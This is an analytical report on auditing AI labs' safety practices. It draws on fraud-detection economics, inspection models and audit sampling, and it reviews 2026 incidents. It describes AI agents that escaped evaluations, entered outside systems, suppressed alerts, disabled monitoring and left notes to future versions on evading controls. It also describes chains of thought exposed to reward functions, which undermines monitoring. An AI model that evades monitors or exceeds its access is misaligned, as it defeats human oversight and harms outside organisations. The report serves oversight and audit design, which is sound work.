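In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward function is given access to the model's chain of thought by mistake, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but leaves out what the model is really doing. Monitors that read the reasoning, which are one of the main tools for catching other problems, would then become less reliable.

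Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the earlier error.

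The 8 per cent measures how often the reward function had access to the reasoning. It does not measure how much this access changed what the model learned to write, which is harder to determine. Anthropic disclosed the error in a report assessing whether the model might take harmful actions on its own, such as undermining safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code. Readable reasoning could help reveal such behaviours, so the error probably makes some of the evidence for such an assessment less reliable.

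Whether this was a deviation depends on what Anthropic had promised. It called the exposure accidental, so it evidently meant to keep the reasoning away from the reward function, but it may not have committed to that publicly. If it had published such a commitment, or had told readers that it did not train its models this way, the error made that statement false for at least three models. Otherwise, the error was a quality control failure that no compliance review would have checked for. To establish a deviation, an auditor would need to find such a statement in a document that predates the training of Opus 4.6.

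Redwood's criticism seems fair in either case. One such error could be bad luck, but a second, larger one suggests that nobody was routinely checking what information the reward function received. Anthropic itself reported the error, so there is no sign of concealment. Users could not have discovered it by talking to the model, because finding it required comparing the training setup with what the company intended, and only people with access to that setup could do so.

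### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

A lab can also search its own records honestly and still miss a case. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Its staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which they believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

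All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to do the first search quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, so the search covered what auditors would call an incomplete population. Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, in August because they had to assemble files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

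Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That is fairly good evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many similar incidents in those records, but finding four known incidents isn't enough to show that the search is reliable. A search with only a 47 per cent chance of finding each incident would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The staff also knew about the four when they designed the search, so they may have made it best at finding incidents like those. A better test would be to have someone else plant a few dozen invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the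 search finds.

### How each case came to light

An anonymous OpenAI employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while", according to the newsletter attacksurfaceai. The employee said agents had left notes in OpenAI's infrastructure for future versions of themselves, with instructions for getting around the company's controls. OpenAI's technical report supports part of this account. It describes agents that left notes from May onwards and shared ways to reach the internet, but it does not establish how many earlier incidents there were. The tip was a useful lead, but an outsider would have needed records to learn the scale.

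The table below groups the cases by how they came to light. The GPT-5.3-Codex row refers to the dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for internal use of that model.

| Channel | Case | What the lab had said or intended | What happened | Time until public | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's disclosure, then the lab's own alert | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolated tests; monitors on nearly all coding traffic | Agents escaped evaluations that the chain-of-thought monitors did not cover | About 8 weeks after staff first saw signs | California alleges that OpenAI knowingly omitted safeguards; OpenAI describes missed signals |
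| State investigation | OpenAI's incident count | A public page on incidents that affected others | Allegedly over 80 acknowledged, 27 disclosed | About 7 weeks from subpoena to lawsuit | Alleged |
| Lab's own report | Anthropic's reward function | Apparently, to keep reasoning away from it | About 8% of chains of thought exposed | Unknown; three models affected | Accident, according to Anthropic |
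| Lab's own report | OpenAI's internal monitoring | Working monitors | Agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lab's own search | Anthropic's first three incidents | Tests without internet access | Models entered outside systems | Unknown | Configuration error, according to Anthropic |
| Preparation of files for an outside evaluator | Anthropic's fourth incident | Tests without internet access | A model entered outside systems | About 8 months | Configuration error, according to Anthropic |
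| Watchdog's reading of public documents | GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards for internal use, on the plain reading | OpenAI applied a narrower reading | Days | Unknown; OpenAI denies a violation |
| Anonymous employee | Earlier incidents at OpenAI | Internal controls on agents | Agents allegedly left notes on how to evade them | Unknown | Unknown |

Hugging Face could detect the attack because it happened on its own servers, and the Midas Project could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published both the policy and the safety report. Neither could have discovered the error in Anthropic's reward function. In the table, gaps that stayed inside a company came to light only through the lab's own disclosures, an employee's tip or a state investigation with subpoena power.

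### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

It is tempting to count these cases and conclude that serious gaps are rare, or that they are everywhere. Neither conclusion follows, because a case has to pass two filters before anyone outside can count it. Somebody has to find it, and somebody has to make it public. If N is the number of gaps that exist, d the chance that someone finds a given gap, and r the chance that a gap becomes public once someone has found it, then

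expected number of known cases = N × d × r.

Eight publicly known cases are about what one would expect from 12 or 13 gaps if d and r were both 80 per cent, or from 133 gaps if d were 20 per cent and r were 30 per cent. Labs also do not publish how many evaluations, training runs and release decisions they made in the same period, so even a complete list of gaps would not give a rate.

The chance of discovery also differs greatly between kinds of gap. A company that is attacked has its own records and a reason to investigate, but a skipped test leaves no such victim. Concealment lowers both d and r, so the public record probably contains too few of the cases that matter most to an auditor. For the same reason, the lack of proven concealment among known cases is only weak evidence that concealment is uncommon.

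The dates of the disclosures also reflect when labs looked more than when things went wrong. Gravestein notes in *The Great Misalignment* that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI all reported incidents of their own within 17 days of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. The underlying events are unlikely to have all happened in those weeks, and Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January. The OpenAI case probably prompted other labs to search, or made it easier for them to publish what they had already found. A lab may have reported no incidents because it had none or because it did not look.

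California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running in July, according to the broadcaster KQED. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under that law to report any of the 80 or so incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies and wants labs to log such incidents systematically. A complete log would let investigators count the incidents each lab had found, but it would omit any the lab had missed.

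The figures in California's complaint are the closest thing so far to an estimate of r for a single lab. If they are accurate and comparable, about a third of the incidents OpenAI had found were public by November. But d remains unknown, because the 80 incidents are only those OpenAI had noticed, and the events of July showed that its agents could be active for weeks before the people in charge understood what was happening.

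## How often is concealed misconduct detected in other fields?

Records of fraud, like the list of known gaps at AI labs, include only detected cases, so they cannot show how many went undetected. Economists have estimated the undetected share by studying a scandal that suddenly put some companies under far more scrutiny than others, and by comparing the results of different inspectors at similar sites.

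### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited roughly a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. One of them was the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke that autumn and led to the collapse of both companies. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine their accounts closely. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also looked for similar scandals at these companies.

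Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment. They counted frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because the frauds were already under way, the new scrutiny could expose them but could not have deterred anyone from starting them.

Some invented figures show how the method works. Suppose fraud comes to light at 9 of every 100 former Andersen clients and at 3 of every 100 other companies. Assume that both groups committed fraud equally often, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every case. Then 9 in 100 companies in each group were committing fraud, and ordinary scrutiny found 3 of those 9, a detection probability of 33 per cent. In general,

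ordinary detection probability = rate found among other companies / rate found among former Andersen clients.

The true rate of fraud cancels out, so nobody needs to know it in advance.

The real sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. The four measures of misconduct included restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published) and enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The counts for each group below are calculated from the totals and ratios that Dyck and colleagues report.

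| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Alleged securities fraud of any kind | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

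Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It pools the first two measures, which cover the problems that a new auditor was most likely to find. Pooling all four gives 0.38. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. The researchers divided that by 0.33 and concluded that about 10 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud, whether or not it was detected.

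The one-third figure is the chance that a fraud becomes public by any route over about two years, not the chance that a particular audit finds it. It also leaves out any fraud that a company's board discovered and quietly stopped. In the formula for publicly known gaps at AI labs, it estimates d × r, the chance that someone finds a gap and that it then becomes public, rather than d alone.

### How far to trust the one-third

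Andersen's reputation makes it look doubtful that its clients committed fraud at the same rate as other companies. Dyck and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the two groups in 1998–2000 on eight indicators, including statistical scores that flag suspicious accounts. None gave statistically significant evidence that Andersen's clients were worse. Misstated accounts were more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4 per cent compared with 13.7 per cent for the rest, but even if that difference was real, correcting for it would raise the estimate for restatements only from 0.34 to about 0.40. Dyck and colleagues also repeated the experiment for 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. If Andersen had simply attracted dishonest clients, the earlier gap should have persisted.

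The extra scrutiny almost certainly did not expose every fraud. Suppose that, in the invented example, it exposed only 60 per cent of them. The 9 known cases among former Andersen clients would then be part of a true total of 15, and ordinary scrutiny would have found 3 in 15, or 20 per cent. The true detection probability is the published ratio multiplied by the share of frauds that the extra scrutiny exposed, so the published ratio is too high if that scrutiny missed any. Alarm after Enron probably also led auditors and regulators to watch the comparison companies more closely than usual, which would raise the published ratio further.

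False alarms would push the estimate the other way. Nearly all the securities cases ended in settlements, so nobody proved intent in court, and a nervous new auditor may have demanded restatements that a calmer one would not have. If 2 of the 9 findings in the example were false alarms, ordinary detection would be 3 in 7, or 43 per cent. The economists call their estimate an upper bound, but that holds only if the findings are real.

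The estimate for frauds exposed by auditors is based on only 21 cases. When Dyck and colleagues excluded communications and transport companies, the estimate doubled to 0.59, and they could no longer statistically rule out full detection. The estimate for restatements stayed between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region they excluded. The one-third figure is therefore most reliable for restatements, which can result from poor judgement as well as deceit, and less reliable for deliberate concealment.

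Other methods produce very different estimates. Dyck and colleagues cite a model by Anastasia Zakolyukina in which 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6 per cent of manipulation is detected. Her definition of manipulation is broader and probably includes many small distortions that few people would look for. A detection rate of one-third is a reasonable working figure for serious misreporting at large listed companies, but it comes from a single episode, and the most obvious flaw in the method makes it too high.

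### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), an earlier paper by the same economists, examined how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 became public. The economists read about 800 news articles per case to identify who had started the chain of events that brought it to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider whom the press had called the whistleblower.

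In 64 cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17 per cent, short sellers 14.5 per cent and stock analysts about 14 per cent. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 per cent each, auditors 10.5 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Dyck and colleagues concluded that people who come across relevant information in their normal work have a large advantage over those who have to look for it. They added that an employee may secretly have tipped off some of the journalists and analysts, so the figure for employees could be too low.

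The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about fraud that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The table lists the most relevant ways these frauds were detected, with the median time from the start of the fraud to its detection.

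| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |

Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips. The median fraud lasted 12 months, but duration rose with the rank of the person responsible, from 8 months for ordinary employees to 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Frauds involving false financial statements lasted 24 months. Only 11 per cent of cases involved no concealment. The most common method of concealment, used in 39 per cent of cases, was to create a false paper document.

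These durations cover only frauds that were eventually detected, so we can't infer from them that investigators find half of all frauds within a year. If, for example, only a third of frauds ever come to light, and half of those do so within 12 months, then only one fraud in six comes to light in its first year.

### Why a channel's share is not its detection probability

The 43 per cent for tips and the 2 per cent for external audits are shares of detected frauds, so they do not measure how well either method works.

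Suppose 300 frauds come to light in a hypothetical population of 1,000. If tips account for 43 per cent of these and external audits for 2 per cent, tips exposed 129 frauds and external audits exposed 6. The chance that a tip exposed a given fraud was therefore about 13 per cent. If there were only 400 frauds, and the same 300 came to light in the same ways, that chance would be about 32 per cent, but the published shares would be the same.

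The shares also depend on how many frauds each channel had a chance to find. Suppose external auditors examined the relevant accounts in only 20 of the 1,000 cases. They found 6 of those 20, a respectable 30 per cent, and still received credit for only 2 per cent of detections. If s is a channel's share of detected cases, D the share of all frauds that come to light, and a the share of all frauds that the channel examines, then

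chance that the channel is the first to expose a fraud it examines = s × D / a.

Here that is 0.02 × 0.30 / 0.02 = 0.30. Surveys of detected cases supply s but neither D nor a.

External audits are much more common in reality than in this example. In the United States and Canada, 74 per cent of the organisations in ACFE's survey had an outside audit of their financial statements, but such audits first exposed only 2 per cent of the frauds there. That is a poor record, though the 2 per cent figure makes it look slightly worse than it is. The median loss across the whole survey was $104,000, and an auditor checking whether a large company's accounts mislead investors may never look at sums that small. The figure also excludes frauds that an audit would have found later if a tip had not exposed them first.

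The choice of respondents may also affect the result. ACFE asked each member to describe the largest case they had investigated, and accepted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. Internal auditors made up 22 per cent of respondents and external auditors 2 per cent. Members can report a fraud that someone else found, so the results need not reflect these proportions, but a survey of external auditors might well produce different results.

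The share of frauds that each group detects can change quickly. In the whistleblowing study, auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Dyck and colleagues also found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where US law often rewards people who report fraud against the government, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Both comparisons suggest that duties and incentives have a large effect on detection, so even an accurate detection probability from one setting may not hold in another.

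### Estimating what inspectors miss

Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, set out a method that needs no scandal. It uses records of inspections, including those that found nothing, and models violation and detection together. An inspector who finds nothing may have visited a compliant site or may have missed a violation. If p is the chance of a violation and d the detection probability, then

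chance of finding a violation = p × d

chance of finding nothing = (1 − p) + p(1 − d).

Suppose two inspectors each visit 100 similar factories, assigned at random. One reports violations at 20 and the other at 10. If neither raises false alarms, the difference must come mostly from the inspectors, and the second is about half as likely to detect a violation as the first. We still don't know what share of violations the first inspector detects. Violations may have existed at 20 of his factories and he caught them all, or at 40 and he caught half.

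To get absolute rates, Feinstein assumes a mathematical form for each of the two processes. One equation relates violations to features of the people or sites under inspection, and the other relates detection to features of the inspector and the case. Feinstein then fits the equations by finding the values that make the observed pattern of findings most likely. In effect, this rates the other inspectors against the best ones in the data.

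Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied this to US tax audits from 1982 and 1985. The average examiner detected about half of the income that taxpayers had failed to report, but examiners differed widely. Differences in detection explained at least as much of the variation in results as differences between taxpayers did. Feinstein estimated the total lost tax for 1987 at $83.7 billion, close to the tax authority's estimate of $84.9 billion. This agreement is some reassurance because the authority had relied partly on re-examining some returns with extra information.

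In one version of the model, examiners seemed slightly worse at detecting inflated deductions than unreported income, although deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to check. Feinstein warned that absolute detection rates are much harder to establish than relative ones, and suggested giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases to calibrate the rest. The 50 per cent also measures something different from the one-third in the Andersen study, because it applies to tax returns that an examiner has already opened.

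Safety inspections are closer to what an auditor of AI labs would do. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) analysed more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its model allowed for violations that inspectors missed and for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. Without the second adjustment, an analyst could count an old violation as new because earlier inspections had missed it. Feinstein used the model to study how detection rates varied among inspectors and how undetected violations related to "abnormal occurrences" at the plants. The second analysis is valuable because it compares the estimates of hidden violations with events outside the inspection findings.

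A simpler method is to compare two inspections of the same plants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, an anti-nuclear group compared the NRC's public reports with confidential ones by the nuclear industry's own inspection institute. The NRC's reports included fewer than half of the shortcomings the institute had identified. However, the institute had made its findings available to NRC inspectors, so the NRC may have known about many of the missing problems and left them out. Low overlap between two sets of reports can therefore result from selective reporting as well as poor detection.

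### How far the figures carry over to AI labs

The Andersen study compared 2,757 companies, but only about a dozen AI companies have safety frameworks. Suppose a scandal put six of them under intense scrutiny, and investigators found deviations at three of those six and at one of the other six. The ratio would again be one-third, but it would be very weak evidence, because if four deviations were distributed at random among twelve labs, at least three would be in the scrutinised group about 27 per cent of the time. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have prompted several labs to search their records, but each lab chose how hard to look, and there was no clear comparison group.

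Feinstein's method would have a similar problem. The NRC found 12,170 safety violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, according to the congressional watchdog GAO, so there was plenty of data on what inspectors find. At a dozen audits of AI labs a year, it would take more than 80 years to reach 1,000 inspections. An auditor might have hundreds of cases a year by counting release decisions or evaluation runs instead of companies. But one executive's instruction can affect every release at a lab, so these cases would be much less informative than the same number of separate companies.

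Financial auditors are also helped by having a ledger that must balance. If a company invents a sale, it has to record either cash or a debt from a customer, and the auditor can ask the bank or the customer to confirm it. The false figure then carries over into the next year's accounts, where somebody has to keep explaining it. In this respect, deviations at labs are probably harder to detect than false accounts, because a lab that skips a safety test doesn't need to invent a matching entry elsewhere, and after the release it may not need to do anything more to keep the secret. Computing records could partly make up for this, but only if the auditor knows what the test should have left in them.

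The speed of AI development affects whether a deviation is discovered in time more than whether it is discovered at all. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by August the company was setting monitoring rules for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. If an auditor takes 12 months to discover that a lab skipped a test, people may already be using a later model, and the lab may have rewritten the policy. A detection probability for AI labs therefore needs a deadline, such as before release or within a month of it.

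Detecting some deviations also takes technical judgement. The Andersen study includes a securities case against the auction house Sotheby's, which had not told investors that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. Sotheby's broke no accounting rule, and the economists doubted that even the extra scrutiny would expose all frauds of this kind. Similarly, a lab could run every required test but make little effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Its records would show completed tests, and an auditor would need technical skill to see that they were weak.

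Labs have many technically skilled employees who might notice deviations from stated safety practice, which should raise the chance of detection. In the whistleblowing study, access to inside information made a group about 15 percentage points more likely to be the one that exposed a fraud. But a large workforce helps only if enough people know about the deviation and are willing to report it. In ACFE's data, frauds with three or more participants lasted a median of 12 months, the same as those with one, so having more people know about a scheme did not obviously bring it to light sooner. Labs also lack some of the outside scrutiny that exposes corporate fraud. Short sellers and stock analysts exposed more than a quarter of the 152 cases, and they had detailed published accounts to work from. Nobody outside the labs has comparable data on safety tests.

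If only a small team knows about a deviation and it harms no outsider, the chance of detection seems likely to be well below one-third unless someone checks for it specifically. The chance could be higher if hundreds of employees can see the deviation. These are judgements based on the differences between the fields, since nobody has measured the rate at AI labs.

Any detection rate may also fall once labs know how the checks work. Heyes (1994) described how companies can make themselves harder for environmental inspectors to inspect, which other researchers have called investing in concealment. Andersen's clients had no such opportunity because they did not know that their auditor would collapse and that other people would soon examine their books. AI labs in Illinois know that their duty to undergo audits begins in January 2028, so any lab that wants to hide something has until then to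 prepare.

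## How many records must an auditor sample?

An AI lab may keep records of thousands of evaluation runs, far more than an auditor can examine closely. Auditors in other fields handle this by drawing a random sample and calculating the chance that it contains at least one deviation. The simplest version of that calculation assumes that the auditor will recognise any deviation in the sample and that the lab has provided a full list of records to draw from. A lab with something to hide has reason to disguise deviations and to leave records off the list.

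### The chance of drawing a deviation

Let f be the share of records in a large population that are deviations. One record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − f, and n records are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n, so

chance of drawing at least one deviation = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5 per cent of a lab's evaluation runs violated its framework, a random sample of 59 runs would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^59). The total number of runs hardly matters once it is large, so a sample of 59 works about as well for five million runs as for five thousand.

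In a small population, every clean record the auditor sets aside raises the share of deviations among the rest, so a smaller sample is enough. If N records include D deviations, the exact formula is

chance of drawing at least one deviation = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction compares the number of samples that contain only clean records with the number of all possible samples. With 10 deviations among 200 release records, again a rate of 5 per cent, a sample of 51 gives a 95 per cent chance.

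A clean sample does not show that the lab has no deviations. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, likewise explains in its guidance on inspecting plants that sampling can never prove a pest is absent. It can only show, with a known degree of confidence, that infestation is below a set level. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 59 runs out of 5,000 can be fairly confident only that fewer than 250 of the 5,000 were deviations.

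Sampling is also a poor way to find a single serious case. If a lab skipped a required test for just one of 200 releases, a sample of 51 would include that release about a quarter of the time, and the auditor would have to examine 190 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Labs make few enough major release decisions for an auditor to examine every one. Sampling makes more sense for evaluation runs and transcripts, where a pattern of deviations usually matters more than a single one among thousands.

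### Deviations that the auditor examines and misses

An auditor can examine a doctored log and accept it as genuine. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, calls this kind of problem nonsampling risk. It says that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement.

Let q be the chance that the auditor recognises a deviation after drawing it. Each draw then exposes a deviation with probability f × q, and

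chance of finding at least one deviation = 1 − (1 − fq)^n.

If concealment lowers q to 0.3, the chance of success with a sample of 59 records falls from 95 per cent to about 59 per cent. The auditor then needs 199 records to get back to 95 per cent. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95 per cent chance of success in a large population.

| Share of records that are deviations | Auditor recognises all (q = 1) | Recognises 30% (q = 0.3) | Recognises 10% (q = 0.1) |
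|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 199 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 | 2,995 |

In a small population, the auditor can run out of records before reaching a 95 per cent chance of finding a deviation. With 10 deviations among 200 releases and q at 0.3, a sample of 51 gives a 55 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a 95 per cent chance requires 173 records. With only one deviation, examining all 200 gives just a 30 per cent chance of finding it.

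Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the auditor has an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting each deviation. If one engineer altered all the logs with the same script, an auditor who cannot spot the alteration in the first log will probably not spot it in the fortieth. In the extreme case, the auditor spots the alteration in every altered log or in none, so the probability of detection cannot exceed 30 per cent, however large the sample.

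Improving the examination can therefore help more than enlarging the sample. An auditor could rerun a few of the tests, or compare the reported scores with the raw outputs, instead of reading several hundred more summaries. Changing the reviewer may also help. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant tended to report 27 per cent more violations than inspectors who had been there before. Jin and Lee concluded that restaurants had learned what particular inspectors cared about, and that inspectors paid closer attention on a first visit. If a new reviewer at an AI lab raised q by the same proportion, from 0.3 to 0.38, the required sample would fall from 199 to 157.

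Nobody has measured q for audits of AI labs. Planted records, like the invented incidents that could test Anthropic's transcript search, would give an estimate, but a determined lab might hide its real deviations better than a tester hides the planted ones.

Close examination can be expensive. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, they reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing fees, and that the AI agents that did much of this analysis were often unreliable. An auditor can use AI to read every transcript in a population, but q then depends on how well the AI reads them.

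### Deviations missing from the population

A larger sample doesn't help if the deviations are missing from the list the auditor samples from. If a lab leaves all 10 bad releases off a list of 200, the auditor receives 190 clean ones, and the chance of detecting a deviation is zero whether the auditor examines 51 releases or all 190. Such omissions can be accidental. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity evaluations missed an incident because staff had unknowingly left out the set of transcripts that contained it.

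To test whether records are complete, an auditor has to start from a separate list of events, preferably one that other people keep for their own purposes, and look for the record that each event should have produced. An ordinary check starts from a record and looks for the event behind it, which can reveal an invented or altered record but not a missing one. For example, an accountant might find customers whom a company left out of its ledger by starting from the warehouse's delivery notes. Asking every customer in the ledger to confirm a debt would not reveal them.

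The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a test of this kind to check whether countries report all their transfers of nuclear material. The exporting country reports the shipment, and the importing country reports its receipt. According to its safeguards glossary, the IAEA matches the two reports and sends each country a quarterly list of imports it has not matched, leaving out very small amounts. A country could hide an import from this check only if the exporter also failed to report it.

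At an AI lab, the independent list could come from the system that assigns computing jobs to chips. Engineers need this system to share out the hardware, and it normally records what ran, when and for how long. The auditor can draw jobs from it and ask for each one's evaluation record. The same sampling formulas apply, so if 10 of 200 evaluation jobs have no record, tracing 51 jobs gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10. If both lists use the same job numbers, the auditor can compare them in full by computer instead of sampling.

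A list of computing jobs can expose a test that the lab ran and then left out, such as a failed evaluation that someone repeated until the model passed, but not a test that the lab skipped, because a skipped test uses no computing. To find skipped tests, the auditor needs a list of every model version that customers or staff could use, taken from the systems that serve the models, and must trace each version to its test results. This list would also include any updated model that the lab had wrongly classed as outside its framework.

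Many of the mismatches will have innocent explanations. Jobs crash, engineers run short trials to fix bugs, and one evaluation may need several jobs. To avoid a lot of false alarms, the auditor has to ask about each unmatched job and compare the answer with other evidence, such as how long the job ran, before calling it a deviation.

Some labs may not have a good enough list of computing jobs. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing. Auditors may also have trouble getting access to the list. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors receive non-public information, including data on how a company allocates its computing. The Illinois audit law grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but a lab and its auditor could disagree about whether that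 covers a complete list of jobs. The test also depends on how easily the lab could alter the independent list.

### When the lab can predict the choice

Random selection makes no use of what the auditor knows about risk. A much more capable model released when a rival was about to launch deserves more attention than a minor update. Auditors therefore often use risk-based selection, examining the items most likely to contain a serious problem. This can fail if the lab also knows which items those are.

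The table compares three ways to select releases for audit from a set of 200, of which 20 are obviously high-risk. It assumes that the auditor recognises every deviation, and it covers two cases. In the first, the lab deviated once, on a high-risk release. In the second, the lab deviated 10 times, only on the other 180 releases, because it expected the auditor to concentrate on the high-risk ones.

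| Selection | Releases examined | Chance of finding 1 deviation, high-risk | Chance of finding any of 10 deviations, all routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51 | 26% | 95% |
| All high-risk releases | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| All high-risk releases, plus 31 random others | 51 | 100% | 86% |

The mixed plan seems best for most audits. It covers the cases where a deviation would do the most damage, and the lab can't safely assume that any group of releases will go unexamined.

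Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector checks whether another party obeys the rules and each side anticipates what the other will do. According to Avenhaus (*Applications of Inspection Games*, 2004), the inspector wants first to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as soon and with as high a probability as possible. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses of this theory in arms control, accounting and environmental monitoring, and treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

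A simple version shows why the choice should be random. Suppose a lab gains b from a deviation that nobody finds and loses c from one that an auditor exposes. The auditor checks any given release with probability π and recognises a deviation with probability q. The lab then expects to gain from deviating if

π × q < b / (b + c).

If the lab would lose nine times as much from exposure as it would gain from deviating, π × q has to exceed 10 per cent to deter it. With q at 0.3, the auditor must check more than a third of releases. If the auditor never checks, the lab has reason to deviate, but if the auditor checks everything and the lab always complies, the checks look like a waste of money and the auditor is tempted to stop. Each side could exploit any fixed plan the other adopted, so both do best to randomise.

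The auditor can improve on this by publicly committing to a randomised plan, such as announcing that it will check 40 per cent of releases without revealing which ones. In a lecture abstract published by MS2Discovery, the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel describes how an inspector can induce legal behaviour through this kind of commitment. It works only if the lab believes that the auditor will carry out the checks and that exposure will harm the lab. More frequent checks do not guarantee better conduct. A later paper on restaurant inspections summarises an experiment by Duflo and colleagues in which doubling environmental inspections at Indian factories led to more citations but had no measurable effect on average emissions.

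The IAEA plans its sampling around an opponent who is trying to avoid detection. Its inspectors start from the amount of material whose loss would matter, called a significant quantity, which is roughly enough for one nuclear weapon. They work out how many containers a country would have to tamper with to obtain it, and then draw enough containers to have a good chance of including at least one of those. A common form of the rule is

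n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, D the number with material missing, and β the acceptable chance of missing them all. For 200 containers, 10 of them short of material, and a β of 5 per cent, the rule gives 52. It is an approximation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, show that the exact method requires the same number of items or up to three fewer, and in this case it requires 51.

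The country can also choose whether to empty a few containers or steal a little from many. Inspectors will easily recognise an emptied container, but they may not draw one. If theSmall thefts are spread across many containers, inspectors will probably draw some of them but may not notice the shortfall. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains that the agency calculates the detection probability for a range of such schemes and reports the lowest.

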